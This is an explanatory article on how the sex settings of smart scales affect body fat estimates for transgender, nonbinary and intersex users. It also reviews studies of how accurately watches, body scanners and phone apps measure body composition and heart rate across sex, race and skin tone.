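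For a person who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, with a resistance of 500 ohms and a reactance of 50 ohms, the equation gives these results:

| Step | Set to female | Set to male |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.10 | −4.10 |
| 0.518 × 28,900 ÷ 500 | +29.94 | +29.94 |
| 0.231 × 70 | +16.17 | +16.17 |
| 0.130 × 50 | +6.50 | +6.50 |
| Sex | 0 | +4.23 |
| Fat-free mass | 48.5 kg | 52.7 kg |
| Fat mass | 21.5 kg | 17.3 kg |
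| Body fat | 30.7% | 24.7% |

The current, height and weight are the same in both columns. The person's resistance would have to fall from 500 to 438 ohms to produce the same 6-point drop without changing the setting.

The 4.229 kg is how much more fat-free mass the men in Kyle's sample had, on average, than women with the same height, weight and electrical readings. The equation adds the full amount to every man's estimate and none of it to a woman's, however muscular she is. It doesn't explain the difference. Albert and Delano mention testosterone, which builds muscle, and differences between men's and women's diets in some cultures, but they argue that nobody has properly separated the biological causes from the social ones.

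The equation adds the same number of kilograms for every man, so the setting matters more for lighter people. Switching it moves the reading by 8.5 percentage points at 50 kg and by 4.2 at 100 kg.

Sex can also affect how a company judges the reading. For its Fitbit Aria 2 scale, Google gives 10–22% as the generally healthy range for men and 20–32% for women. The person in the table is within the range for women when the scale is set to female, at 30.7% body fat, but above the range for men when it is set to male, even though that reading is lower, at 24.7%.

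Companies keep their equations secret, and these may differ from Kyle's. Some researchers have published separate equations for men and women, in which every coefficient can differ. Others have published separate equations for lean, average and obese people. Withings publishes neither its equations nor a description of the people it used to derive them. Albert and Delano could establish only that the app asked for gender, height, age and whether the user was an athlete.

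Kendra Albert is nonbinary, was assigned female at birth, and had built muscle and taken some medical steps to transition. When Maggie Delano switched Albert's profile from the picture of a person in a skirt to the one in trousers, Albert's body fat reading fell by 10 percentage points. In Kyle's equation, switching sex changes the result that much only for someone weighing about 42 kg, so Withings probably gave the setting more influence than Kyle did. Albert had no DXA scan, so nobody knows which reading was more accurate.

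### Three ways to change the scale

Albert and Delano consider three ways in which a manufacturer could respond.

A manufacturer could drop sex from the equation by rerunning the regression on the measurements it already has, but the average error across all users would increase. For example, if it simply gave everyone half of Kyle's sex term, the 70 kg person would get a reading of 27.7%, which is 3 points too low for the average woman with those measurements and 3 points too high for the average man. Rerunning the regression would do somewhat better, because height and weight partly predict sex.

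Albert and Delano leave open whether the loss of accuracy would matter much, given how inaccurate the technology already is. Among the studies that Withings listed for researchers, they found only one that tested body fat readings. In that study, the scale's average error was over 25% of the reference value, or more than 7 percentage points for someone with 30% body fat. Albert and Delano also accept that users who are happy with a male or female setting might resent the loss.

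At least one device seems to estimate body fat without using the person's sex. In *Selection of Sex Does Not Affect Body Composition When Using the InBody770*, Oberlin, Mohan and colleagues (2025) scanned 11 women and 11 men on the InBody770, a more elaborate machine than a smart scale. They scanned each person once with each sex setting, in random order. The women averaged 33.6% body fat on one setting and 33.5% on the other, and the men averaged 15.1% on both. A sex term like Kyle's would have moved these averages by 5 or 6 percentage points. The machine still gave very different results for women and men, but part of that gap was real, because the men were lean for men and the women were not lean for women.

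Oberlin and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that transgender people can choose either setting without losing precision. All 22 participants were cisgender, and the study did not compare the readings with DXA. An equation that doesn't use sex might therefore still be wrong for everyone on hormone therapy, by the same amount under either setting. The manual doesn't make clear that the choice has no effect, so gym staff may keep asking people for their sex.

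A less drastic change is to add a third, "sex/gender neutral" setting that uses the equation without sex, so that only people who choose it lose accuracy. Albert and Delano think this could help some intersex people, nonbinary people who have taken some medical steps, and nonbinary people who have taken none but would accept a less accurate number rather than call themselves male or female. They insist that the calculation has to change along with the menu. On Garmin's watches it doesn't, according to *Gender Settings* (2026), part of a Garmin watch manual. The user must choose a sex during setup and can later change it to "Not Specified", but any algorithm that needs a binary answer then uses the original choice.

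Albert and Delano would prefer to stop using sex as a proxy and ask about the characteristics it stands in for. An app could ask optional questions about hormone status or whether the user carries fat around the waist or the hips. This might also improve accuracy for cisgender users, since a broad-shouldered woman and a slight one currently get the same sex term. But researchers don't yet know which characteristics account for the 4.2 kg or how to measure them cheaply at home. Finding out would take years of basic research, whereas a company could drop the sex variable or add a neutral setting using the data it already has.

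### Does the setting nearest one's hormones work?

Most people who own a scale with male and female settings have to choose one. Albert and Delano advise transgender, nonbinary and intersex users to choose male if their testosterone is in the normal male range and female if it isn't. They infer from studies of hormone therapy that hormones affect body composition more than other sex characteristics do. They also expect the scale's reading to be inaccurate on either setting, and recommend using it only to follow changes over time.

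Later research partly supports this reasoning. *Nutritional Monitoring During Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy* (Tosi, Lisso and colleagues, 2026) reports average changes in the first year of treatment, taken from meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies.

| | Lean mass | Fat mass |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender men taking testosterone | +3.9 to +5.0 kg | −2.1 to −2.6 kg |
| Transgender women taking oestrogen, usually with a drug that suppresses testosterone | −2.4 kg | +3.0 kg |

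Comparing these figures with Kyle's 4.2 kg doesn't show whether a transgender man should switch settings after a year. New muscle holds water and lowers the body's resistance, so the equation already counts part of the gain on either setting. The sex term covers only the difference that remains between men and women with the same electrical readings, and average changes in lean mass don't show whether hormones close that gap.

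Hormone levels also change faster than body composition. In *Changes in body composition and nutritional requirements of transgender people*, Frenser and Fischer (2024) report that after a year of hormone treatment, transgender women and men had fat and lean mass between those of cisgender women and cisgender men.

*One-year changes in body composition and phase angle* (Avcı, Kara and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in 20 people assigned male at birth who were starting feminizing hormones. After a year, their average testosterone had fallen from 561 to 40 nanograms per decilitre, close to the 30 in a comparison group of cisgender women. Under Albert and Delano's rule, they should all have used the female setting. But their median fat-free mass was still 49.9 kg, compared with 39.9 kg in the cisgender women, and the difference remained after adjusting for height.

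Avcı and colleagues measured fat-free mass with a bioimpedance device but don't state which sex setting they used. If they left it on male throughout, the setting could have produced part of the 10 kg difference. Their figure for the change over the year is even less reliable, because they report that median fat-free mass fell by almost 11 kg and median fat rose by only about 2 kg, while average BMI hardly changed.

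#### The same women on both settings

In *Body Composition by Bioimpedance in Transgender Women, Cali, Colombia* (2026), Valenzuela-Gallego, Becerra-Granados and colleagues assessed 25 transgender women twice each on a clinical device, once with it set to male and once with it set to female. Twenty-two of the women were taking hormones or had taken them, most without a doctor's prescription.

| Result | Male setting | Female setting |
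|---|---|---|
| Median body fat | 21.8% | 27.7% |
| Fat mass for height "elevated" | 12 of 24 | 7 of 24 |
| Skeletal muscle "normal" | 16 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Waist "elevated" | 5 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

The gap in median body fat is about as large as in the worked example, and the male setting again gives the lower percentage but classifies more people as having too much fat. Each woman's waist was measured once, with a tape measure rather than electrically, and eight more women exceeded the limit for women than exceeded the limit for men.

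Valenzuela-Gallego and colleagues report that the difference in body fat was not statistically significant. That is odd for two readings of the same people, and may mean that the calculation treated the readings as coming from two separate groups. The study also didn't use a reference method or measure hormone levels, so it can't establish which setting was more accurate for any of the women. The choice still matters, because a dietitian who used the male setting would have told two thirds of these women that their muscle was normal, while one who used the female setting would have told most of them that it was too low or unusually high.

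#### Four men with a reference measurement

Buosi, Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Anthropometric Equations in Estimating Body Fat Percentage in Transgender Men*, did have a reference measurement, but only four participants. They tested equations based on skinfolds (the thickness of pinched skin and the fat beneath it) rather than on electrical resistance, but the same problem arises because these equations also come in male and female versions. The table compares the results of one widely used pair of equations from 1974 with body fat measured by air displacement.

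| Participant | Time on testosterone | Reference | Male equation | Female equation | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 39.2% | 33.7% | 40.5% | Female |
| 2 | 18 months | 15.9% | 24.2% | 31.1% | Male |
| 3 | 18 months | 30.7% | 25.3% | 32.2% | Female |
| 4 | 60 months | 32.2% | 34.8% | 41.6% | Male |

All four men were taking testosterone. If it had brought their levels into the male range, Albert and Delano's rule would have been to use the male equation for all of them, but that equation was the better choice for only two. The female equation was the closer match for the man who had taken testosterone for six months, and the male equation was closer for the man who had taken it for five years, so Buosi and colleagues suggest that the length of treatment matters.

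Time on testosterone can't be the only thing that matters, because participants 2 and 3 had both taken it for 18 months and got opposite results. Participant 2 did strength training and was very active, while participant 3 exercised little. Taking a value between the results of the two equations wouldn't have helped either, because the reference figures for participants 2 and 4 lay outside that range. With only four people, any of this could be chance. The reference values may also be off, because air displacement assumes a density that testosterone may alter.

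#### What the advice is worth

Tosi and colleagues conclude that bioimpedance readings agree less well with DXA when the sex setting doesn't correspond to the person's physiology. This supports choosing the setting that matches the person's body rather than their birth certificate. They also find that no equation or validated setting for transgender people is available for routine use. Hormones change how much water the body holds and where, which directly affects the electrical reading, so a scale may report a gain or loss of lean mass when only body water has changed. Like Albert and Delano, they would use the method mainly to follow one person over time on the same setting.

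The advice is therefore most convincing for someone who has taken hormones for several years. It is weakest in the first months of treatment, when a blood test can already show a new hormone level but muscle and fat have barely begun to change. A user at that stage would probably do better to wait before switching.

The rule also leaves some people without a good answer. A nonbinary person who takes a low dose of testosterone may have a level between the usual female and male ranges. The rule puts them in the female setting, but only because one of the two settings has to be chosen. For a nonbinary person who takes no hormones, the rule gives the setting that matches their sex assigned at birth, unless something else has altered their hormone levels. That setting may well produce the better number, but the person still has to describe themselves as something they are not to use the scale.

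Choosing the setting by blood testosterone would give the wrong result for some intersex people. People with complete androgen insensitivity have testosterone in the male range or above it, but their cells can't respond to it, and most grow up as women. The rule would put them on the male setting even though testosterone has not given them a typical man's muscle. Testosterone changes body composition through its effect on tissue, which the blood level usually but not always indicates.

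### What current products ask for

Manufacturers give conflicting instructions. Garmin recommends choosing the sex assigned at birth because, it says, most fitness algorithms are binary. That advice is for its watches and may not hold for body composition.

The scale maker Tanita advises in *Which gender setting do I choose when I am transgender* that users can change the setting after a year of hormone therapy, or earlier if they prefer. It admits that the result may still be inaccurate, because some people's bodies keep changing after two years and others hardly change at all, but says it has no better guideline. Tanita developed its formulas using people's birth-assigned gender and says there is too little research to adjust them. Waiting a year for the body to change fits the evidence better than relying on the current hormone level alone, although participant 3 in the skinfold study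 was still closer to the female equation after 18 months.

Since Albert and Delano tried its scale, Withings has changed its wording and now calls the profile field "Assigned sex" in *How To Update Personal Information on Your Profile*. This is clearer than pictures of a skirt and trousers, which Albert and Delano wanted replaced with words. But in *Body composition data is inaccurate*, Withings tells users with implausible readings to check that they have entered their "gender" correctly. A transgender man who follows that instruction could replace the assigned sex in his profile with his gender.

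A trans man who has taken testosterone for five years would choose female on a Garmin watch and, if he took "assigned sex" literally, on a Withings scale. He would choose male under Albert and Delano's rule, and Tanita would allow this. Albert and Delano want manufacturers to explain why they ask for sex or gender, so that users can work out which answer suits their bodies. Of these companies, Tanita comes closest to explaining this.

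Tanita also recommends keeping to one setting and treating the readings after any switch as a new series. With Kyle's equation, switching the setting from female to male would lower the 70 kg person's estimated fat by 4.2 kg, even if their body had not changed.

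## How accurate are body-composition devices for women, men and different racial groups?

In published tests, a smartwatch's body fat readings were somewhat closer to the reference for women than for men, while a phone app's were much closer for men. Evidence on race is more limited. The most detailed test used a body scanner with the researchers' own software, and other studies merged several racial groups or included only one.

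### A smartwatch tested on women and men

Samsung's Galaxy watches estimate body fat electrically, as smart scales do, but the current runs from hand to hand. The wearer touches two metal buttons on the watch with two fingers of the other hand. In *Wearables for health monitoring*, Carrier, Melvin and colleagues (2025) compared the Galaxy Watch5 with DXA in 56 women and 52 men. They also tested the InBody 770, the clinical machine whose male and female settings Oberlin and colleagues had compared.

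| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average body fat by DXA | 30.1% | 20.3% |
| Watch: mean bias (DXA minus watch), points | −0.52 | −1.26 |
| Watch: mean absolute error, points | 2.51 | 3.26 |
| Watch: mean absolute percentage error | 9.19% | 19.92% |
| InBody: mean bias (DXA minus InBody), points | +4.80 | +4.34 |
| InBody: mean absolute error, points | 4.85 | 4.61 |
| InBody: mean absolute percentage error | 17.32% | 25.66% |

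Carrier and colleagues subtracted each device's reading from the DXA value, so a negative bias means that the device read too high. On average, the watch overestimated body fat by half a percentage point for women and by 1.3 points for men. The InBody underestimated it by more than 4 points for both.

The watch's absolute error was 30% larger for men than for women, but its percentage error was more than twice as large. Much of that larger gap arises because percentage error is absolute error divided by body fat, and the men had about a third less body fat. The women's absolute error of 2.51 points is 8.3% of their average body fat but would be 12.4% of the men's, so the same absolute error would make the men's percentage error about 50% larger. The men's actual error of 3.26 points is 16.1% of their average body fat. Their percentage error is higher still, at 19.92%, because it averages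 each person's percentage, which gives very lean people a lot of weight.

The same effect appears in the InBody results, where the absolute error was slightly larger for women but the percentage error was much larger for men. The effect is reversed for skeletal muscle, which makes up more of men's bodies. The watch was off by about 6.5 percentage points for both sexes, which was an error of 22.2% for women and 18.3% for men.

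#### The equivalence test

Carrier and colleagues concluded that the watch was acceptably accurate only for women, based partly on an equivalence test. A small study can easily fail to find a significant difference between two methods even if they differ, so an equivalence test requires evidence that they are close. The researchers choose a window of acceptable average error, and the device passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval of its mean bias lies inside that window.

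The equivalence window was 5% of the group's average DXA value in either direction, so it was wider for groups with more fat: ±1.5 points for women and ±1.0 for men. From the published figures, the 90% interval works out at about −1.2 to +0.2 for women and −2.2 to −0.3 for men. The women's result passed only because their window was wider, while the men's would have failed with either window.

#### How far the result reaches

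The sample is too small to settle whether the watch is more accurate for women. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the 95% confidence interval for the 0.75-point gap in absolute error at −0.1 to +1.6 points, which just includes zero. However, Brandner, Tinsley and Graybeal (2022), in *Smartwatch-Based Bioimpedance Analysis For Body Composition Estimation*, also found a larger overall error for men. They had 186 participants and a more thorough reference method, so the difference is probably real, at least for early watches of this kind.

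Leanness may explain part of the difference in the watch's error between men and women. The lines that Carrier and colleagues fitted to their data predict a watch reading of about 14% for a man with 10% body fat by DXA, and 28.5% for a man with 30%. At 20% body fat, the predicted readings are 21.4% for a man and 22.0% for a woman, so the watch overstates the woman's body fat slightly more.

All the participants exercised at least three days a week, so the results may not hold for inactive people. Carrier and colleagues use "diverse" to describe their sample's range of age, BMI and body fat. They did not report or analyze race. Samsung paid for the study but had no role in analyzing the data or submitting the article.

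The Watch5 is also an old model. The technology site Wareable describes a trial that uses the Galaxy Watch 8, which is three generations newer. Carrier and colleagues note that manufacturers rarely disclose how their algorithms change between generations, and recommend testing each new one.

Samsung's *Measure your body composition with a Wear OS Galaxy smart watch* gives one figure for everyone, claiming a "98% correlation" with DXA. A correlation shows whether people with more fat get higher readings, and it can be high even if every reading is wrong. In the study by Carrier and colleagues, the InBody's body fat readings correlated better with DXA than the watch's did (0.96 against 0.93), although its average error was five times as large. The watch's correlation was also higher for the sexes combined (0.93) than for women (0.92) or men (0.88) separately. The women had more fat on average,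 so combining the groups widened the range of values, which tends to raise the correlation.

### A body scanner tested in five racial and ethnic groups

Wong, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and Precision of 3-dimensional Optical Imaging for Body Composition*, analyzed data from 634 people in the Shape Up! Adults study, which recruited across categories of sex, age, ethnicity and BMI. The Fit3D ProScanner, a commercial body scanner, recorded each participant's body shape while they stood on its rotating platform for about 45 seconds. Each participant also had a DXA scan.

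The researchers summarized each body shape in a few numbers and used regression to predict fat mass from them, with separate formulas for women and men. The formulas could also use age and BMI, but not ethnicity. Because the researchers used their own software, the results don't show how accurate the scanner's standard report is for a gym customer.

The table gives the average difference between the scanner and DXA. Here a positive number means that the scanner's estimate was too high.

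| Group | Women | Fat mass (kg) | Body fat (points) | Men | Fat mass (kg) | Body fat (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 80 | +0.64 | +1.38 | 71 | +0.29 | +0.50 |
| Black | 70 | −0.81 | −1.11 | 62 | +0.42 | +0.57 |
| Hispanic | 47 | +0.36 | +0.63 | 32 | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 28 | −1.55 | −2.24 | 16 | −1.45 | −1.88 |
| White | 107 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 98 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

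The differences were statistically significant for Asian, Black and Pacific Islander women and for Pacific Islander men. The groups add up to 332 women and 279 men, 23 fewer people than the stated sample. In the article's text, the differences in fat-free mass for the three groups of women appear as −1.6, 1.7 and 3 kg, but these numbers are percentages. The differences in kilograms are −0.64, 0.81 and 1.55.

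Weighting the five groups by size gives an average fat-mass bias of −0.09 kg for women and +0.01 kg for men. The method almost guarantees averages this close to zero, because regression makes the errors cancel across the people used to fit the formula. If the estimates are too low for one group, they have to be too high for others.

When Wong and colleagues added ethnicity to the formula, the differences between groups disappeared. This is expected in the sample used to fit the formula, because giving each group its own adjustment brings that group's average error close to zero. The result doesn't show that the adjustment would work for new people, and it doesn't identify what caused the differences.

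Wong and colleagues suspect that body shape is a cause of the errors. After they adjusted for age, fat mass and fat-free mass, the groups' average shapes still differed. Black women, for example, had longer legs and shorter torsos on average. A formula that estimates fat from shape can wrongly treat such differences as differences in fat.

The scanner underestimated Black women's fat by 0.81 kg and overestimated Black men's by 0.42 kg, although the men's figure could be due to chance. Splitting the results by race alone would have hidden part of the problem, because the average for Black women and men together is an underestimate of only 0.23 kg.

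Body size affected accuracy more than race did for some people. The scanner overstated body fat by 3.1 percentage points in 24 underweight women, more than in any racial group. In three underweight men the overstatement was 7.1 points, but Wong and colleagues count these men among the 19 of 24 subgroups with no difference because the result, from so few people, was not statistically significant. Errors for individuals were typically about 3 kg of fat, larger than most of the average errors for groups.

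#### Who is missing from the results

The study excluded people whose hair did not fit under a swim cap, which may have ruled out some people with long braids or locs. It also excluded anyone who had had body-altering surgery, such as breast augmentation or liposuction. That rule probably excluded transgender people who had had chest surgery, whose body shape might well make the formula less accurate. Another 48 people had a missing or unusable body scan. If scans failed more often in one group, the accuracy figures would not reflect that.

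The US National Institutes of Health funded the study. One of its authors advised Styku, which sells body scanners, and Hologic, which made the DXA machines. Another sat on a medical advisory board at Tanita.

### Would separate equations for each group help?

Wong and colleagues suggest that group-specific equations might improve the estimates for the five groups with significant differences. Kyusa, Kruger and de Lange-Loots (2023), in *Differences in calculated body fat percentage estimated from published equations*, call for equations specific to age, ethnicity and sex for South Africans. They entered the electrical readings of 574 young women into six published equations, and the women's median body fat ranged from 30.5% to 38.4% depending on the equation.

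The device's own software gave a median of 33.2% for the Black women and 27.3% for the White women. The choice of equation could therefore change the result by more than the difference between the groups.

This shows that the choice of equation matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that each group needs its own. Kyusa and colleagues had no reference measurement, so they could not tell which equation was most accurate for Black or White women. They also cite researchers who found that one equation for all races was more accurate than race-specific ones. An equation that used leg length or another measured trait might reduce the errors without asking for anyone's race, but none of these studies compared such an equation with a race-specific one.

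### Consumer watches and phone apps

Tests of consumer products have so far shown less about race than the scanner study did. *Next-generation smart watches to estimate whole-body composition using bioimpedance analysis* (Bennett, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested Samsung's watch in a multiethnic sample. According to the Samsung news site SamMobile (2022), the watch was the Galaxy Watch4, and 75 of the 109 people recruited completed the study. Split evenly across five racial and ethnic groups, those 75 would have made only 15 per group. A diverse sample makes the overall average more representative, but it doesn't show that the watch is equally accurate for every group.

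Samsung funded this study too, according to Shepherd Research Lab's *Samsung Bioimpedance System Evaluation Study*. The lab's summary describes the readings as accurate "after systematic correction". Researchers can find and remove a consistent error by comparing the watch's readings with those from a DXA machine, which someone using the watch at home can't do.

#### Waists and hips from photographs

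*Evaluation of automated anthropometrics produced by smartphone-based machine learning* (Graybeal, Brandner and Tinsley, 2023) tested two phone apps, MeThreeSixty and myBVI, that estimate waist and hip size from photographs. It compared results from the versions available between March and July 2022 with tape measurements in 69 women and 46 men.

The apps underestimated women's waists by 3 cm or more on average, but men's by no more than 0.6 cm. A waist of 88 cm or more counts as abdominal obesity in women, so an app that reads 3 cm too low would miss a woman whose waist measures 90 cm.

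Some of the difference may come from where the researchers placed the tape. They measured everyone at the top of the hip bone, while the apps may measure at another height. Waist circumference usually varies more along the torso in women, so the same mismatch would produce a larger error for them. Graybeal and colleagues also mention clothing, since high-waisted tights can cover or reshape the area the app measures.

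Both apps overstated hip size more for Black participants than for White ones. But the Black participants were heavier on average, half of them had obesity, and every participant with severe obesity was Black. Graybeal and colleagues suggest that in very heavy people the abdomen can hang into the area where the app measures the hips. To separate this effect from race, the researchers would have needed Black and White participants of similar size.

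#### A 2026 test that merged minority groups

In *Assessing body composition via a smartphone computer vision application*, Sisohor, Ambegaonkar and colleagues (2026) tested a Spren app that estimates body fat from two photographs. They compared it with an InBody 570 and the BOD POD, an air displacement chamber, in 29 women and 20 men.

For women, the app's body-fat readings were 3.9 points higher than the BOD POD's and 3.0 points higher than the InBody's. For men, the three methods did not differ significantly. The app probably overstated women's body fat, since it read higher than two quite different methods, though neither is a top-quality reference.

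The results for race are much harder to interpret. Because most racial groups had only a few members, Sisohor and colleagues compared 22 White participants with 27 "minority" participants. The table shows the average differences in body fat, with the figures marked "about" calculated from the others.

| Difference in body fat (points) | White | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| App minus BOD POD | about +1.5 | +2.7 |
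| App minus InBody | +2.3 | about +0.7 |
| InBody minus BOD POD | about −0.8 | +2.0 |

The app looks less accurate for minority participants when compared with the BOD POD, but less accurate for White participants when compared with the InBody. The difference between BOD POD and InBody readings also varies between the two groups, so the study can't establish which group the app measures more accurately.

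Sisohor and colleagues tested whether the differences among the three methods depend on the group (an interaction). The p-value was 0.026 for fat mass, 0.014 for fat-free mass and 0.053 for body fat percentage, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. All three quantities come from the same measurements, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the groups differ in fat mass errors but not in body fat percentage errors.

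The app study's minority group included seven Asian, seven Black and eight Hispanic participants. Combining them could hide errors in opposite directions. In the scanner study, for example, average bias ranged from −1.55 to +0.64 kg across the four groups of women other than White women, but was −0.14 kg when those groups were combined. The minority participants in the app study were also 12 years younger on average than the White participants, and the app asked for each person's ethnicity, which its formula may use.

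Another phone app had smaller gaps between groups. Sisohor and colleagues cite a 2022 test by Majmudar and colleagues that compared the app with DXA. The mean absolute error was 2.7 points for Black participants and 2.0 for White participants, and 2.3 for women and 1.9 for men.

### When the reference method is wrong by a different amount in each group

Air displacement relies on an assumed density for fat-free mass, so its error differs between two groups if one group's fat-free mass contains more water than the other's.

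The four-compartment model reduces this problem by measuring more of the body's components. Researchers weigh the participant, measure body volume by air displacement and measure bone mineral by DXA. To measure body water, they have the participant drink a known dose of deuterium oxide, or heavy water, and check a few hours later how diluted it is in saliva or urine. One widely used version then calculates:

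fat mass = 2.748 × volume − 0.699 × water + 1.129 × bone mineral − 2.051 × weight

Volume and water are in litres and the rest in kilograms. Suppose two people each weigh 70 kg and have the same volume and bone mineral, but one has 2 litres more water. Air displacement estimates the same body fat for both. The four-compartment model estimates 1.4 kg less fat for the person with more water, a difference of 2 percentage points in body fat.

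Most device studies use DXA because it takes minutes rather than hours and needs only one machine. It separates bone, fat and other soft tissue, but relies on assumptions about the water in lean tissue. Compared with the four-compartment model, DXA has read about 2 points too high, with averages between 1.5 and 2.4 points for Asian, Black, Hispanic, multiracial and White participants. Albert and Delano report that DXA reads too low compared with CT scans, so the direction of the error depends on the reference method. An error that is similar in every group has little effect on comparisons between groups, but DXA alone could produce a gap of less than a point between two racial groups.

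The offset matters more for judging a device's overall accuracy. If DXA also read 2 points too high in Carrier and colleagues' study, the watch's average error would rise from 0.9 to 2.9 points, and the InBody's would fall from 4.6 to 2.6. The two devices would then have similar biases in opposite directions, and the watch would no longer pass the equivalence test for women.

DXA machines can also differ from each other. In the scanner study, body fat percentages from the Hawaii site needed a correction of about 5% to match those from San Francisco. For someone with 40% body fat, that is 2 percentage points, nearly as much as the scanner's bias for Pacific Islander women. If the Hawaii site examined most of the Pacific Islander participants, a small flaw in the correction would look like a racial difference in the scanner's accuracy.

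#### Measuring body water directly

*Deuterium oxide validation of bioimpedance total body water estimates in Hispanic adults* (Tinsley, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested how well two laboratory impedance devices estimate body water, from which such devices calculate body fat. The study compared the devices' estimates with deuterium oxide measurements, rather than DXA, in 70 women and 60 men (the abstract reverses these numbers).

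One device, the ImpediMed SFB7, was within about 0.3 litres of the reference measurement of body water on average for both sexes. The other, the RJL Quantum V, read an average of 1.0 litre too low for women and 0.6 litres too low for men. If water makes up 73% of fat-free mass, the Quantum V's errors would overstate body fat by about 1.9 points for the average woman in the study and 1.0 point for the average man.

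Earlier studies that compared impedance devices with DXA in Hispanic adults found larger errors for women. Tinsley and colleagues found that the devices they tested performed similarly for both sexes, with minor exceptions. They suggest that the earlier difference may have come from DXA or from the step that converts water into fat-free mass. The share of water in fat-free mass varies widely, and they cite a range of 64% to 80% among Hispanic adults.

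The study included only Hispanic adults, so it can't show whether the devices are more or less accurate for them than for other ethnic groups. Most participants were Mexican American, and the results may not apply to people of Caribbean origin who would also select "Hispanic" on a form.

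## Do optical heart-rate, oxygen and calorie estimates vary with skin tone, sex or race?

In recent tests on exercise bikes, watches measured heart rate almost as accurately on dark skin as on light skin, although in one test people with darker skin had more missing and very inaccurate readings. Calorie estimates were far less accurate than heart-rate readings and got worse as body fat increased. The clearest evidence of a racial gap is for blood oxygen, but it comes from hospital devices, and researchers have rarely tested watches for one.

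### From light to heart rate

Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse with light. Green LEDs on the back of a watch shine into the skin, and a sensor records how much light comes back. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the small vessels of the wrist, and because blood absorbs green light, slightly less returns. The recording is a large, steady signal with a small ripple for each heartbeat. Software filters out noise and counts the ripples, so 12 ripples in six seconds give a reading of 120 beats per minute.

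Melanin, the pigment in the outer layer of the skin, absorbs some of the sensor's light on the way in and again on the way out. *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* (Fine, Branan and colleagues, 2021) explains that melanin absorbs ultraviolet light most strongly and visible light less as the wavelength increases, so it blocks more green light than red. Darker skin makes the ripples that heartbeats produce in the returning light shallower but doesn't change their number, so the heart rate is wrong only if the software can no longer tell the ripples from noise.

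Body fat may weaken the signal more than melanin does. *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) cites computer simulations in which the pulsing part of the signal, relative to the steady part, shrank by up to 15% between the lightest and darkest skin but by over 60% between normal weight and severe obesity. People with obesity tend to have thicker skin with fewer small blood vessels, and a deeper artery at the wrist. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) also lists wrist circumference as an influence on the signal. One possible reason is that a rigid watch sits less closely on a thin wrist and lets in outside light.

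Movement shifts the sensor over the skin. It can also cause "signal crossover", in which the software wrongly counts a regular motion as the pulse. The device might then show a heart rate of 150 for someone who takes 150 steps a minute.

Finally, each company's software has its own rules for filtering and rejecting the signal. Bent, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, note that some devices seem to drop readings that fail an internal quality check. This leaves fewer bad readings but more gaps.

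### Heart rate and skin tone

Early reports suggested that watches were less accurate on dark skin. Bent and colleagues cite research in which inaccurate readings were up to 15% more frequent on dark skin, and note that some manufacturers recommended their devices only for light skin or for use at rest. But of the ten studies a 2023 review found, four reported worse accuracy on darker skin, four reported no difference and two had mixed results. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) report in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* that all ten classified skin tone by eye or by questionnaire.

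Bent and colleagues recruited 53 people, spread evenly across the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The participants sat, breathed deeply, walked and typed while wearing a reference electrocardiogram (ECG) patch, which records the heart's electrical activity. They did this three times to test six devices, four of them consumer products.

Skin type had no significant overall effect on heart-rate error. At rest, the mean absolute error was highest for type VI, the darkest (10.6 beats per minute), and lowest for type V, the second darkest (8.6). Error varied much more between devices. The Apple Watch 4 was off by an average of 4.4 beats per minute at rest and 4.6 during walking, while the Biovotion Everion, a research device, was off by 16.5 and 19.8.

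This result doesn't prove that the devices work equally well on all skin. The study had only about nine people per skin type. Errors on the consumer devices at rest had a standard deviation of 5.4 beats per minute, so an average over nine people is uncertain by roughly plus or minus 4. Bent and colleagues also found that the effect of skin type differed significantly between devices, which they traced to the Everion, so an average over all six devices can hide a problem with one of them.

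#### Missing and discarded readings

Mulholland and colleagues measured skin colour with a colour meter where each device was worn. Their 28 participants, 10 of them Black and 16 White, rested, cycled for 40 minutes at increasing intensity and rested again. They wore an Apple Watch Series 8, a Garmin vivosmart 5 and a SlateSafety armband, which employers use to monitor workers. A chest strap provided the reference heart rate.

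Skin colour did not predict the size of the error for the Apple or Garmin device. The armband's error was about 1 beat per minute larger on the darkest skin than on the lightest. Mulholland and colleagues compare this to the result in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones* (Hung, Serwa and colleagues, 2025), which tested a Fitbit Charge 5.

These figures cover only the readings left after Mulholland and colleagues removed outliers, meaning readings with errors far from the average. The ten participants with darker skin (an individual typology angle below 10°) made up 36% of the sample but produced 56% to 62% of the outliers, depending on the device. Per person, they produced between two and three times as many outliers as the other participants.

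The armband also lost 20% of its readings for no apparent reason, and 85% of the lost readings belonged to the same ten people, so nearly half of their armband data was missing, compared with about 5% for everyone else. With so few people, one or two failed sessions could explain much of that gap. Bent and colleagues found no significant difference in missing data between skin types, but they could examine only the consumer devices. Still, a company that reported only the 1-beat difference would mislead readers about how well the armband worked for these participants.

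#### A 2026 test by sex, BMI and skin type

Kostrna and colleagues tested four watches on 31 women and 27 men at a university in Florida. All the participants were Hispanic, their average age was 23, and 25 of them had a BMI of 30 or more. They alternated between moderate and vigorous effort on a recumbent bike for ten minutes while holding its side handles, which kept their arms still. On average, the watches' readings differed from a chest strap's by 2.5 to 3.9 beats per minute. A common industry standard for consumer wearables allows an error of 5 beats per minute or 10%.

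Women and men had similar absolute errors, percentage errors and mean bias. Only the intraclass correlation differed significantly, and it was lower for women. This statistic measures the errors relative to the spread of heart rates, so it falls when heart rates cover a narrower range, even if the errors stay the same. A narrower range among the women may explain the result, because women tend to have higher resting heart rates and all the participants exercised at the same share of their estimated maximum.

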